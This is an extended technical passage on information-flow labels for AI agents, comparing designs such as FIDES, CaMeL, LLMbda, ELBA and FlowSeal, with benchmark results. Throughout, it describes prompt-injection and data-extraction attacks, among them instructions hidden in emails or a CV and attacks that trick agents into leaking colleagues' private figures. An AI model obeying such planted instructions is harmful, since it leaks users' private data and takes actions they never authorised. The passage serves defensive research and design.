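The text of a message is a poor guide to its label, because an attacker can write "this message is public" at the top of an email. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that a trusted component outside the model must attach the tag that records where each input came from. Processors similarly look up the permissions of a part of memory, rather than inspecting its bytes, to decide whether its contents are executable. A classifier that looks for salaries or passwords could still make a label stricter without breaking confidentiality, but letting it loosen a label risks disclosing private data.

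Labels also have to travel between tools and agents. Microsoft's prototype puts them in `_meta`, a field that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets aside for extra information. Programs that don't know about labels can ignore it. For Alex's inbox, a simplified version might look like this:

```
"_meta": {
  "com.github.ifc/labels": {
    "$.emails[0]": {
      "integrity": "untrusted",
      "confidentiality": ["alex", "priya"]
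    },
    "$.emails[1]": {
      "integrity": "untrusted",
      "confidentiality": ["alex", "marco"]
    }
  }
}
```

Each key is a path to one part of the tool's result. The subject line and body of an email take the label of the whole email. The list of emails has no label of its own, so it gets the join of its parts' labels, and only Alex can read the list.

Few MCP servers produce such labels yet, so Microsoft has released an open-source gateway that sits between an agent and ordinary servers and adds them. For each tool, whoever sets up the gateway must describe the structure of the output, write a function that computes the labels, and write or choose a policy. Cruder rules take less work. The gateway can treat everything in a tool's arguments as something that may reappear in its result, mark results from the open web as untrusted, and mark results from any tool that requires a login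 as private.

A policy can look up the current readers at the sink. Microsoft's example for Teams, the company's workplace chat service, fetches the channel's members just before the agent posts and removes those who may read the message from the list. For the summary labelled {Alex}, that leaves Priya and Marco, so the policy asks the user whether to show it to them. The policy skips this check and allows the message if the context is trusted, since no attacker could have caused it. So if the mail tool labelled colleagues' email as trusted, this policy would not catch an honest mistake like the reply to Marco.

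### How GitHub labels its data

GitHub added labels to its own MCP server in 2026, based largely on whether a repository is public or private. pkg.go.dev's *ifc*, the documentation of the labelling code, gives a rule for each kind of data. Some of them are:

| Data | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | Untrusted | Same as the repository |
| Files in a public repository | Untrusted | Public |
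| Files in a private repository | Trusted | Private |
| Releases | Trusted | Private if the repository is private or any release is a draft |
| Security alerts | Untrusted | Private |
| List of collaborators | Trusted | Private |
| The user's own profile | Trusted | Private |

The code treats files in a public repository as untrusted because outsiders can contribute to them, whereas only collaborators can change files in a private repository. It also treats security alerts as untrusted because they include the suspicious code they report.

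Microsoft describes issues from private repositories as trusted, but the documentation lists all issues as untrusted. The stricter rule is better for a shared workplace, because if Marco is a collaborator on a private repository, he can file an issue containing instructions for Alex's agent. He might also be able to put the instructions in a file, which both rules would label as trusted.

The label is just "private" and doesn't name the readers. The client, not the server, has to look up the actual readers when data is about to leave. A client that skips the lookup can't distinguish one private repository from another, so it might let an agent copy Priya's budget into a repository that Marco can read. The rule against posting private data publicly would not prevent this, because neither repository is public.

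### Wrong and missing labels

A GitHub search can return issues from several repositories at once. *Add ifc label for search_issues tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026), a proposed change to the server's code, first labelled such a result "public" if any of the repositories was public, so one public match would have made every private issue in the result look public too. The label should have been "public" only if all the repositories were public. When all of them were private, the code correctly limited the readers to people who could read every repository.

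A colleague spotted the error in review, and the developer fixed it before the code was merged. The automated tests missed it because one of them expected the wrong answer. The terminology may have contributed. The least upper bound of two reader sets is their union when sets are ordered by size, with intersection as the greatest lower bound, but it is their intersection when sets are ordered by strictness, as in Denning's relation. The first version of the proposal called its rule a least upper bound, and the current documentation calls the correct rule a greatest lower bound.

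Labels can also go missing. An early version of *Add ifc label for get_file_contents tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026) queried GitHub to check whether a repository was private and fell back to "public" if the request failed, so a temporary fault could have made a private file look public. After review, the code leaves the label out instead, which is safe only if the client treats unlabelled data as restricted. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command shell for agents with a configurable default for unlabelled files. Its example default is untrusted and readable only by the user. A default like this causes some unnecessary blocks but prevents a failed lookup from causing a leak.

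### Data with mixed content

A label covers a whole item, even when different people may read different parts of it. A user's GitHub profile includes a public name, but the server labels the whole profile private because it also includes the number of private repositories the user owns. A list of releases is labeled private if it includes even one draft.

GitHub also gives a search result a single label instead of one for each item. The result reaches the agent as one block of text, and once the items are in the same context, the agent could copy any of them anywhere. According to pkg.go.dev, separate labels would encourage the unsafe release of a "public" item that had arrived with private data. Microsoft's labels for individual fields are useful only if the client can keep the fields apart, for example by hiding some of them from the model.

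Kim and colleagues' shell uses even coarser labels, assigning one to everything from a network address, so all of GitHub shares a label. In their example configuration, that label is untrusted and public. If the shell used Alex's login to download a private repository, it would label the files public unless someone had configured it differently. Kim and colleagues suggest deriving a more precise label from the login credentials.

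Even a label for a single email can be wrong about part of it. Suppose Priya pastes a paragraph from a confidential board paper into a message to the whole team. The mail tool uses the recipient list to label the entire message as readable by the team, although the board had not allowed the team to read that paragraph. No rule for combining labels can recover the board's restriction, because it was lost before the data entered the system.

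### Changing groups and revoked access

A label can store the names of a group's members or a reference to the group. Unlike a list of names, a reference stays current when membership changes, but it requires a lookup at each check. The first version of GitHub's search labels fetched the readers along with the results, and gokhanarkan estimated that 30 results from 30 private repositories would take 60 requests. Looking up readers only when data is about to leave avoids most of these requests and gives a more recent answer.

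Looking up a channel's current members does not show who will read a message later. Suppose Alex's agent posts Priya's preview in a channel where only Alex and Priya are members. The check passes, but Marco joins the next day, scrolls up and reads the preview. To prevent this, the platform has to hide old messages from new members, check the labels again when someone joins, or count everyone who might join as a reader from the start.

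Revoked access raises a similar problem for summaries. Suppose Priya shares the preview as a document with Alex and Marco, and Alex's agent saves a summary of it labelled {Alex, Priya, Marco}. If Priya then revokes Marco's access to the document, the summary's label still lists him as a reader.

One remedy is to keep a list of sources with each summary and work out its readers again at every use:

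readers(summary) = readers(source₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(sourceₙ),

with the current readers of each source. Marco would then lose access to the summary at the same moment as the document. This gives up some of the economy of Denning's join, since one stored label is no longer enough and the agent has to remember what it read. The platform also needs a rule for sources that someone has deleted. If a deleted source drops out of the formula, deleting Priya's document would make the summary *more* widely readable, so its last known restrictions have to stay. And if Marco has already read the summary, changing its label will not make him forget it.

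## Tracking labels through a language model

When a program adds Priya's sales figure to Marco's headcount, an interpreter can see which values went into the sum and join their labels. A language model computes each token of its output (a word or part of one) from all the tokens in its context. Any of them may have affected the result, and the interpreter can't see which ones did. The safe rule is to give everything the model writes the context label, the join of the labels of everything in the context.

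This rule is crude. If Alex's agent has the sales preview in its context and writes "Thanks, see you at three", the sentence gets a label that keeps it from Marco. But the model might have written something different, or nothing, if the figures had been better, and nobody can rule that out by reading it.

### The tracking loop in FIDES

FIDES, Microsoft's agent design, applies this rule in ordinary code around the model. In the simplest version that Costa and colleagues describe, the code keeps the conversation so far and a label for it, and repeats five steps:

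1. A message arrives with a label. By default, the user's request and the standing instructions are trusted and public.
2. The code adds the message to the conversation and joins its label to the context label.
3. The model reads the conversation and proposes a tool call or a final answer. The choice of tool and all its arguments get the context label.
4. Before a tool call runs, a policy engine compares its labels with the rules for that tool.
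5. If the call passes, the tool runs. Its result gets the join of the labels of the call, the arguments and any stored data the tool read. Anything the tool writes to storage gets the same label.

The result then returns to the first step as a new message. If the call fails the check, the version that Costa and colleagues tested reports the violation to the model, which can then try something else.

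Suppose Alex asks the agent to deal with the unanswered email, and the employer lets the agent send messages only to people who may read everything in the agent's context. The table shows the label as an integrity level and a set of permitted readers.

| Step | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Alex makes the request | Trusted, everyone |
| 2. The agent opens Marco's email | Untrusted, {Alex, Marco} |
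| 3. It tells Marco that Alex has his message | Untrusted, {Alex, Marco} |
| 4. It opens Priya's email | Untrusted, {Alex} |
| 5. It tries to send Marco a fuller answer, and the policy engine blocks the call | Untrusted, {Alex} |

As with the summary of the two emails, the agent may write to Marco until it opens Priya's message, and after that it may write to neither of them. This build-up of restrictions is called label creep. The context label never loosens during a conversation, so an agent that reads enough mail can eventually write only to Alex.

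### Two policies and what they cost

The example uses one of the two basic policies in FIDES, the confidentiality policy, which requires every recipient to have permission to read the data. The other policy allows consequential actions, such as paying an invoice or deleting mail, only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. If the employer also applied this second policy to email, the agent could not send Marco even the first reply, because his message had made the context untrusted.

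The confidentiality policy alone does not stop prompt injection. An instruction in Marco's email could still make the agent delete Alex's calendar, because deleting it sends no data to anyone. The policy for consequential actions would stop the deletion, but on its own it would not catch an honest mistake in a trusted context.

FIDES checks tool calls but by default does not check final answers, on the assumption that they are harmless because they go to the user. That assumption fails in a team channel, where Marco can read the agent's answer to Alex. Costa and colleagues note that the loop can check every action, including final answers, and a shared workspace needs this. Web searches need the confidentiality check too, because the search terms leave the company.

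Costa and colleagues tested both policies with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack, with injections planted in the data. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, they found that 152 injections succeeded against the simple loop without checks and none succeeded with checks. But they had marked a type of data as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, so the labels were correct by construction. A real workplace would have to work out where attacks can come from.

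The checks also blocked a lot of legitimate work. With no attack under way, the agent completed this share of its tasks:

| Tasks | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% |

Performance on travel tasks did not drop, because the policies let many of their tools run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaked. A newer model might order its steps better, but something still has to read an email before any model can act on it. FIDES's full design recovers some of the lost tasks by hiding data from the planning model.

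### When the label itself depends on a secret

A context label can leak information if it rises in some runs but not in others. Suppose a program keeps its main conversation public and learns in a separate one whether sales fell short. If they did, it adds Priya's explanation to the main conversation, which raises the label. Either way, it then asks the model for a lunch suggestion in the main conversation and tries to post it in the channel. The check blocks the post only if sales fell short, so Marco can learn about the shortfall from whether the suggestion appears. If the program continues after a blocked post, it can repeat this in ten separate conversations and reveal ten yes-or-no facts about the figures.

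LLMbda prevents this with its rule against changing public state inside a secret branch. Garby and colleagues took the rule, known as no-sensitive-upgrade, from earlier work by Austin and Flanagan. Write pc for the label of the choices that led to the current step, and ℓ for the label of the conversation. The program may add a message only if

pc ⊑ ℓ.

In the lunch example, pc is {Alex, Priya} and ℓ is everyone, so the program halts when it tries to add Priya's explanation and never reaches the remaining facts. The rule allows adding secret text to a public conversation when the choice to add it was public. In the earlier table, the agent opens Priya's email because Alex asked it to deal with the mail, so the label rises in the same way whatever the email contains.

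The rule also halts some harmless programs. If the lunch program were written to report only to Alex, nothing would reach Marco, but the rule would still stop it at the same point. A programmer can avoid this by raising the label before the test. In LLMbda, the program would fork the conversation, send the fork a message labelled {Alex, Priya} in every run, and only then test the figures. The main conversation stays public, but anything the fork returns is secret, even if the test is negative.

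Garby and colleagues do not separately measure how this rule affects performance, but they built an agent in LLMbda and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with every label rule switched on. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, the earlier defence, did without its policy checks. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. So a strict rule need not make an agent ineffective, at least if the agent's program is designed to work within it.

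### Regenerating an answer from fewer inputs

Another way to limit label creep is to find out which inputs the model needed. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2024. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method identifies the messages that influenced a response, discards the rest and regenerates the response from those that remain. The new response is about as useful and may have a less restrictive label.

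For example, Alex's agent may have both emails in its context while it tells Marco where the office keys are. If the analysis finds that Priya's email did not influence the reply, the system removes that email and regenerates the reply. The new reply gets the label {Alex, Marco} and can be sent to Marco. The system regenerates the reply because the first draft might still contain information from Priya's email that the analysis missed. The model cannot copy that information into the new reply once the email is out of its context.

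However, the method chooses the smaller context after looking at the full one. Suppose Marco asks whether he can order new monitors. If sales are fine, the preview doesn't affect the answer, so the system drops it and Marco gets a reply. If sales are bad, the preview does affect the answer, so the system keeps it and the check blocks the reply. The label depends on the secret, which no-sensitive-upgrade is meant to prevent. Looser labels of this kind protect the content of a reply better than they hide whether a reply arrived.

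### Measuring influence with the model's Jacobian

Geometric Information Flow (*GIF*; Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), from Columbia University, gives each part of the context a numerical score for its influence on the output. A model first converts every token to a list of numbers called an embedding. *GIF* adds small random noise U, of variance τ, to the embeddings of one span of text, such as Priya's sentence about sales, and leaves the rest of the context unchanged. The model then samples its next token, Y. *GIF* measures the span's influence by the mutual information I(U; Y), which is how much the token reveals about the noise.

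Computing this exactly is infeasible for a large model, so GIF uses the Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how the model's internal state responds to tiny changes in the span. A second matrix, W, turns that state into a score for each possible next token. A third, F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, describes how changes in those scores shift the token probabilities p. Together they give

M = JᵀWᵀFWJ and GIF = ½ log det(I + τM).

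For a small change u to the embeddings, ½uᵀMu approximates how far the distribution of the next token moves. The score is high when many such changes move it a lot. The main theorem, which Štorek and colleagues checked in Lean, is

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ),

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ as the noise gets smaller. The proof first compares the noisy outputs with the model's undisturbed output instead of with their own average, which can only make the result larger. For small noise this comparison averages (τ/2) tr M, where tr M is the sum of M's diagonal entries, and the GIF score differs from that only by a term of order τ².

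In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. The instruction scores 82 bits, the employer's hiring criteria 27 and the remaining text 16. The scores point to the sentence responsible, whereas a context label would only show that the CV was untrusted.

The guarantee is much narrower than non-interference because it covers only tiny changes to embeddings and a single next token. Marco, however, wants to know which of two different texts was in the context. Suppose the agent writes "hold off on hiring" whenever sales have fallen at all. Nudging the embeddings of "down 12%" may barely affect that advice, so the score can be close to zero even though replacing the words with "up 8%" would reverse the advice.

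The formula also gives low scores when the model is confident. With two possible next tokens, F is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. A model that is nearly certain when it copies Priya's figure could therefore get a lower score than one that is less certain. Ranking the spans that feed into the same token avoids this problem, but using a fixed threshold for "no influence" doesn't.

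Štorek and colleagues mostly used rankings. They tested whether private or malicious text ranked higher in runs that broke a policy than in runs that did not. Their score is the probability of telling a bad run from a good one, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over six models and counting the 50 highest-ranked tokens, GIF scored 0.91 and 0.92 on two prompt-injection benchmarks. It scored only 0.75 on AgentDAM, a privacy-leak benchmark, even though the private tokens were identified in advance. A method based on the model's attention weights scored lower on all three, including 0.57 on AgentDAM.

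Computing the Jacobian requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model don't have. In tests on AgentDojo, a small substitute model produced almost the same detection results as the agent's own model, but the theorem applies only to the model that GIF analyses. GIF is therefore useful for finding suspicious text to show a reviewer, but a low score is a weak reason to loosen a label on Priya's data.

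### Three levels and a check on every write

Many privacy defences skip labels and instruct the model to judge each request. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested how well such instructions hold up against someone like Marco, who asks for things without injecting any commands. They devised three attacks:

- The attacker asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document.
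- The attacker lists true and false claims in a shared page and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing secret, but the remaining entries are the answer.
- The attacker asks for a one-word reply by email, while a shared page asks for the details.

The FlowSeal defence has three levels: private records at the top, the agent's working memory in the middle, and outside recipients at the bottom. Labels build up as the agent reads, much as in FIDES. Code outside the model intercepts every read, write and share. It lets writes to trusted recipients through and blocks writes to blacklisted ones. For any other recipient, a separate language model compares the proposed text with the private records and decides whether to release it.

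The table gives the share of private items that leaked in 105 scenarios, each run three times. The baseline is a detailed prompt that tells the model to verify identities and wait for consent.

| Attack | Prompt only | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting false claims | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

Agents also completed more harmless tasks with FlowSeal than with this prompt, 72.4% against 44.7%. In a smaller trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack extracted 34.7% of the private items from an agent with another prompt-based defence and none from an agent with FlowSeal.

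How much of this is due to the labels? Shim and colleagues repeated the shared-document attack with the release checker replaced by a fixed answer:

| Release checker | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Blocks everything | 1.3% | 0% |
| Allows everything | 24.9% | 79.4% |

No harmless task succeeded when the checker blocked everything, because every recipient in the tests was unknown and the data owner ignored all requests for permission. With a checker that allowed everything, leakage was only slightly lower than the 28.4% measured without interception. So most of the improvement depends on the second model's decisions. The code around it ensures that the model is consulted even when an attacker has confused the agent.

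Three levels are enough for a single owner of private data and a set of outsiders. In the running example, Priya's preview and Marco's email would have the same level, so the agent could not determine from the levels alone which of the two it may quote to Marco. FlowSeal avoids this problem by also storing a list of authorised readers with each record.

The policy engine in FIDES is ordinary code. Shim and colleagues incorrectly write that FIDES relies on the language model to enforce its policies, which would leave it open to the same attacks. They did not run FIDES in their tests. The confidentiality policy in FIDES should stop the deletion attack if the employer has classified deleting an entry from a shared page as sending data to the page's readers.

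### Carrying labels from one query to the next

The context label no longer protects a result if the agent saves it, starts a new conversation and reads it back without its label. Girrens and Wang (2026) designed *SPA*, an agent that keeps each result with its label. After each query, SPA stores every result's value, its label and a description of what the value is. When the next query arrives, the planning model sees only the description.

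Suppose Alex asks on Monday for a summary of Priya's preview, and on Friday asks the agent to post it in the team channel. SPA handles Friday's request as follows:

1. The planning model reads the request and the description "summary of the quarterly preview". It writes a complete plan, which is to retrieve the summary and post it.
2. A checker goes through the plan and gives the retrieved summary its stored label, {Alex, Priya}, joined with the label of any choice that led to the retrieval.
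3. The checker finds that Marco can read the channel and rejects the whole plan before any tool has run.

SPA does not send a rejected plan back to the model for another try, so nobody can use repeated rejections to probe the labels. Having a complete plan also helps the checker track implicit flows, because it can examine both branches of every condition in advance and give each branch the label of the data that the condition tests. The drawback is that the agent can't change its plan when a tool returns something unexpected.

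Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five queries, in which later queries need earlier results. With label checks on, the agent retrieved the right stored result in 89.9% of cases where one existed, but completed only 35.3% of the tasks, compared with 62.5% without the checks. Most of the loss came from integrity rules, which rejected plans that passed untrusted results to tools requiring trusted input. An employer that only wanted to keep Priya's figures from Marco could relax those rules and keep the confidentiality labels, though the experiments don't show how many tasks that would recover.

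The tests show little about security across queries. Attacks succeeded in 0.3% of runs without label checks and 0.2% with them, so planning in advance had already stopped nearly all attacks. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack was a weak test of instructions that lie dormant in storage. They also did not test the case where a curious colleague asks about something the agent saved days earlier.

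## Keeping private data out of the planning model's context

A context label gets stricter only when data with a stricter label enters the context. If Alex's agent could handle Priya's sales preview without showing it to the planning model, which chooses the next tool call, the label would not change and the agent could keep writing to Marco.

Several designs keep private data out of the planning model's context, and we can compare them using the same request. Alex tells his agent, "Summarise Priya's report and send it to those allowed to see it." The report is the sales preview, so the summary may go to Alex and Priya. We assume that an email's recipient list is trusted and readable by everyone, so the planning model can see who received the report but not what it says. Marco has also asked in the channel where the office keys are.

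### Variables the planning model cannot read

The full version of FIDES, Microsoft's agent design, adds hidden variables to its label-tracking loop. Costa and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. A tool returns a labelled result, and ordinary code compares its label with the context label.
2. If the result would make the context label stricter, the code stores it under a new name, such as `#report`, and shows the planning model only the name. Otherwise the code makes the same comparison for each part of the result and hides only the parts that fail.
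3. The planning model can use the name as an argument in a later tool call.
4. Just before the call, the code replaces the name with the stored content and its original label. The policy engine then checks the call.

In the simple loop, the choice of tool and all its arguments share the context label. With variables, the choice and each argument have their own labels. For example, the decision to send an email can be trusted and public while the body is untrusted and readable only by Alex and Priya. A policy can then require a trusted decision and trusted recipients but allow an untrusted body.

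The check at the sink is still necessary. The planning model can't restate Priya's figures, but it could address an email to Marco with `#report` as the body. The policy engine would block that email because the content still has its label.

Variable names can also reveal how many messages there are if the mail tool labels only the text of each message and leaves the list public. The planning model can then count the messages, and Marco might infer from its behaviour that Priya has written. If the list has the joined label of everything in it, FIDES puts the whole list in one variable, which hides the count as well.

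With variables alone, the agent can forward Priya's report to the right people. It can't summarise the report, because no model has read it.

### A second model that reads but cannot act

In 2023, Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern as a remedy. The planning model has tools but never reads the hidden content. That content goes to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. FIDES lets the planning model call the quarantined model as a tool. The tool takes a question and some variables and returns its answer in a new variable. Alex's request then runs as follows.

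| What the planning model does | What it gets back | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Opens Priya's email | Recipients Alex and Priya, body `#report` | Trusted, everyone |
| Asks the quarantined model to summarise `#report` | `#summary` | Trusted, everyone |
| Emails `#summary` to Alex and Priya | `#receipt` | Trusted, everyone |
| Tells Marco where the keys are | "Sent" | Trusted, everyone |

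The variable `#summary` has the joined label of everything the quarantined model received, here {Alex, Priya}. FIDES also hides the receipt, because it gives the result of a tool call the labels of the call's arguments. The agent can still answer Marco at the end, which it could not do in the simple loop after opening Priya's email.

Hidden instructions in the report can affect the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing an instruction for the quarantined model to write an empty summary. But the instructions can't change the recipients or start another tool call, since they never enter the planning model's context.

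Text that actually combines two people's data keeps its restrictive label even with isolation. Only Alex may still read a joint summary of Priya's report and Marco's email.

### CaMeL's programs and permitted readers

In FIDES the planning model chooses one step at a time. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has it write a complete program before any tool runs. For Alex's request, a simplified program might be:

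```
report = read_email(sender="priya", subject="Sales preview")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this", report.body)
send_email(to=report.recipients, body=summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program. According to Girrens and Wang, CaMeL tags each value with where it came from and which principals may receive it. The interpreter would work out that Alex and Priya may receive `summary`, and the policy for `send_email` would check the email's recipients against that list. The planning model receives none of the values, not even the recipients' names.

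Each tool has its own policy, written as code, so CaMeL can express rules that a simple comparison of labels can't. But, as Girrens and Wang point out, the protection depends on somebody writing every policy correctly.

The interpreter also has gaps. Garby and colleagues found that when an untrusted value is inserted into fixed text, the interpreter treats the result as trusted. Putting "Here is the summary:" in front of the quarantined model's answer could therefore remove the warning that an outsider may have influenced the answer.

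A program can also fail halfway. CaMeL then sends the error to the planning model so that the model can write a new program, but the error may depend on hidden data. A message such as "cannot convert 'down 12%' to a number" would put Priya's figure in the planning model's context. CaMeL censors error messages to limit such leaks, but without a formal guarantee.

### Forked conversations in LLMbda

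FIDES and CaMeL both build the split between two models into their architecture. In LLMbda, the language for writing agents, the programmer creates the split where a task needs it. In simplified notation, the summary takes one line:

```
summary = fork (clear; ask("Summarise this: " + report))
```

`clear` first empties the forked copy of the conversation, so the model sees nothing but the report, and only the answer comes back. The answer gets the forked conversation's label, {Alex, Priya}, and the main conversation stays public.

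If a programmer leaves out `clear`, the model that reads the report also sees what Alex said earlier, which helps if he explained what kind of summary he wants. But instructions hidden in the report could then make the model copy other parts of the conversation into the summary. LLMbda's non-interference theorem covers the program with or without `clear`, because it holds for every program in the language.

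### Subagents that keep their tools

Suppose Priya's report says last year's figures are in a spreadsheet on the company's drive. A good summary would compare the two years, but a quarantined model has no tool for opening the spreadsheet. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system in which the model that reads private data can still call tools.

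ELBA's agents act by writing programs in Haskell, a programming language whose types specify what effects a piece of code may have. A type checker examines each program before it runs. An existing Haskell library, LIO, tracks a current label that rises as the program reads data, much like a context label. Alex's request would go like this:

1. The main agent starts a subagent inside `toLabeled`, an LIO function that runs part of a program separately and lets its label rise there.
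2. The subagent reads the report, fetches the spreadsheet and writes the summary. If it tried to post in the team channel at this point, LIO would stop it, because Marco can read the channel.
3. `toLabeled` returns the summary as a sealed value with its label. The main agent's own label doesn't change.
4. The main agent passes the sealed summary to a messaging tool, which checks the label against the recipient.

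The subagent still can't use every tool. A web request can carry private data in its address, so Zhou and colleagues' policies block web requests once an agent has read sensitive data. If the subagent needs a competitor's results for comparison, it has to look them up before it opens the report.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any property Haskell's type system guarantees for ordinary programs still holds when the programs call agents. Their proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that queries a model, type-checks the returned program and runs it. The language's guarantee already covers any such function, so it holds whatever program the model writes. The guarantee is therefore as strong as the library behind it. ELBA also asks the model for a new program only after a type error, before the rejected program has called any tool, whereas CaMeL may retry after a program has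 already handled real data.

### One run for each audience

All of these designs keep track of which data went where. Secure multi-execution avoids the tracking by running the whole task once for each audience and giving each run only what its audience may see. Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (2010), developed it for ordinary programs, with web pages as the main application. For reader sets, their rules become:

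- The run for audience A receives the real data from a source s if A ⊆ readers(s), and a placeholder otherwise.
- The run for audience A may write to a sink t only if readers(t) = A. The system silently drops its other output.

In the running example there are four audiences.

| Run for | Priya's report | Marco's email | Where it may write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex, Priya, Marco | Placeholder | Placeholder | Team channel |
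| Alex, Priya | Real | Placeholder | Email between Alex and Priya |
| Alex, Marco | Placeholder | Real | Email between Alex and Marco |
| Alex | Real | Real | Alex's notes |

The second run writes the summary and sends it to Priya. The other runs may try to do the same, but the system drops their emails to her. The reply to Marco comes from the third run, which was never given the report. Marco therefore gets a reply that can't contain Priya's figures, whereas a label check would have blocked a reply that drew on them.

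Devriese and Piessens proved two theorems about programs run this way. First, every program satisfies a strong form of non-interference, provided the system always gives priority to the runs with the loosest labels. After any number of steps, an observer has seen the same output whatever the secrets are. This guarantee also covers a program's timing and whether it finishes, which LLMbda's theorem doesn't. Second, if a program was already non-interferent and finishes normally, the method doesn't change its output at all. So the method changes the output only of programs that would have leaked or might not have finished.

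Sometimes the change is unwelcome, as when Alex tells the agent to cancel Friday's team lunch if there is a shortfall. The channel's run has only a placeholder, so its decision doesn't depend on the actual sales. Marco learns nothing about them, but the agent may cancel the lunch after an excellent quarter, and no error message would warn Alex. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Secure Multi-Execution*, later developed a version that allows declassification, which a request like this needs.

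The other drawback is that the program must run once for each audience. If the runs are sequential, the time grows with the number of audiences. Running them in parallel takes less time but more memory. Devriese and Piessens tested the method in a JavaScript engine with two levels, and some programs finished sooner than normal because one run could work while the other waited for input. For an agent, each run means paying for another set of model calls. A workplace of ten people has 1,023 possible audiences, but the platform needs a run only for those that the task's data and sinks involve. *Faceted Secure Multi Execution* (Schmitz, Algehed and colleagues, 2018) extends the approach to unlimited sets of labels, which a platform needs if each principal can set its own rules.

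No published system seems to apply secure multi-execution to language models. The safety argument should apply to them too, since a model can't repeat a report it never received. But Devriese and Piessens proved their theorems for a deterministic language, and a model that samples its words could give Priya and the channel inconsistent accounts of the same meeting.

Tools are a harder problem because many of them both take an action and return a result, and four runs should not place the same order four times. Devriese and Piessens let one run make the call, while runs with stricter labels wait for the result and reuse it. This works if all the runs make the same calls in the same order. But a run that has read Priya's report might call a public search tool that the channel's run never calls, and it would then wait forever for the result.

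### Tasks whose next step depends on hidden content

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final answer solve it whatever the data are. Let T(d) be the set of sequences that solve the task when the stored data are d. The task is data-independent when

⋂ T(d) ≠ ∅,

where the intersection covers every d that might occur. Forwarding Priya's report is data-independent, and so is summarising it if the quarantined model counts as a tool. "Do whatever Priya's report asks me to do" is data-dependent, because the planning model can't choose the next tool without knowing what the report asks.

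They sorted the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark accordingly:

| Tasks | Variables are enough | A quarantined model must read the data | The next step depends on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

For the tasks in the last column, FIDES lets the planning model open a variable, which raises the context label as if the data had never been hidden. FIDES can also have the quarantined model answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, and show the planning model only that answer. The restriction limits how much an answer can reveal about the data, but the answer still reveals some information.

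CaMeL can handle some of these tasks if the planning model writes a branch for each possible case in advance. For example, its program can include one branch for when sales are down and another for when they are up. But the model can't write branches in advance for a to-do list that might contain any task.

A subagent in ELBA can read the list and act on it, as long as its actions stay within the compartment. If Alex wants the agent to propose a call to Priya whenever her report shows a shortfall, the subagent can read the report and send the message, because Priya may see everything that influenced it. But Marco may not see what influences the lunch notice, so that notice needs declassification however the models are arranged.

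### What the AgentDojo results can and cannot tell

All the designs above except secure multi-execution have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests prompt injection against one user's agent. It doesn't include colleagues with partial access who ask the agent questions, or check whether a reply to one person contains another person's secrets. The results therefore provide little evidence about leaks between users, and more about how much useful work an agent can still do under these restrictions.

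The FIDES experiments are even further from the case of Alex and Marco. Costa and colleagues hid data only when it was *untrusted*, not when it was confidential, and left confidentiality to the policy checks. In 2025, they measured how many tasks GPT-4o completed with the checks on and no attack under way:

| Tasks | Labels only | With hidden variables | With a quarantined model too (FIDES) |
|---|---|---|---|
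| Office work | 37.0% | 48.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 73.0% | 44.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 37.5% | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 20.0% | 35.2% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four groups, FIDES completed about 50% of the tasks, 8 percentage points more than labels alone. With o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, the gain was 16 points. The middle column somewhat overstates the benefit of hidden variables, because the agent sometimes guessed what it couldn't read and the benchmark sometimes accepted an incomplete result. Results on the travel tasks got worse because the policies there had blocked little to begin with, and GPT-4o often used the variables badly. FIDES with o1 completed 68% of the travel tasks.

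Hiding data from the planning model reduces task completion even when the checks are off. In that setting, FIDES's completion rate was 23.7 points lower than the simple loop's on GPT-4o and 6.3 points lower on o1. The paper's introduction gives the smaller figure, which applies only to o1, the stronger model. With the checks off, 21 injections also succeeded against FIDES, because the planning model could still open a variable and follow instructions inside it. None succeeded against the version whose variables the planning model could never open.

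Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda, called Randori, on the banking tasks in July 2026. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times and repeated some of the tests with CaMeL:

| Agent and model | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 |
| CaMeL without policy checks, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 |
| CaMeL with policy checks, GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 |
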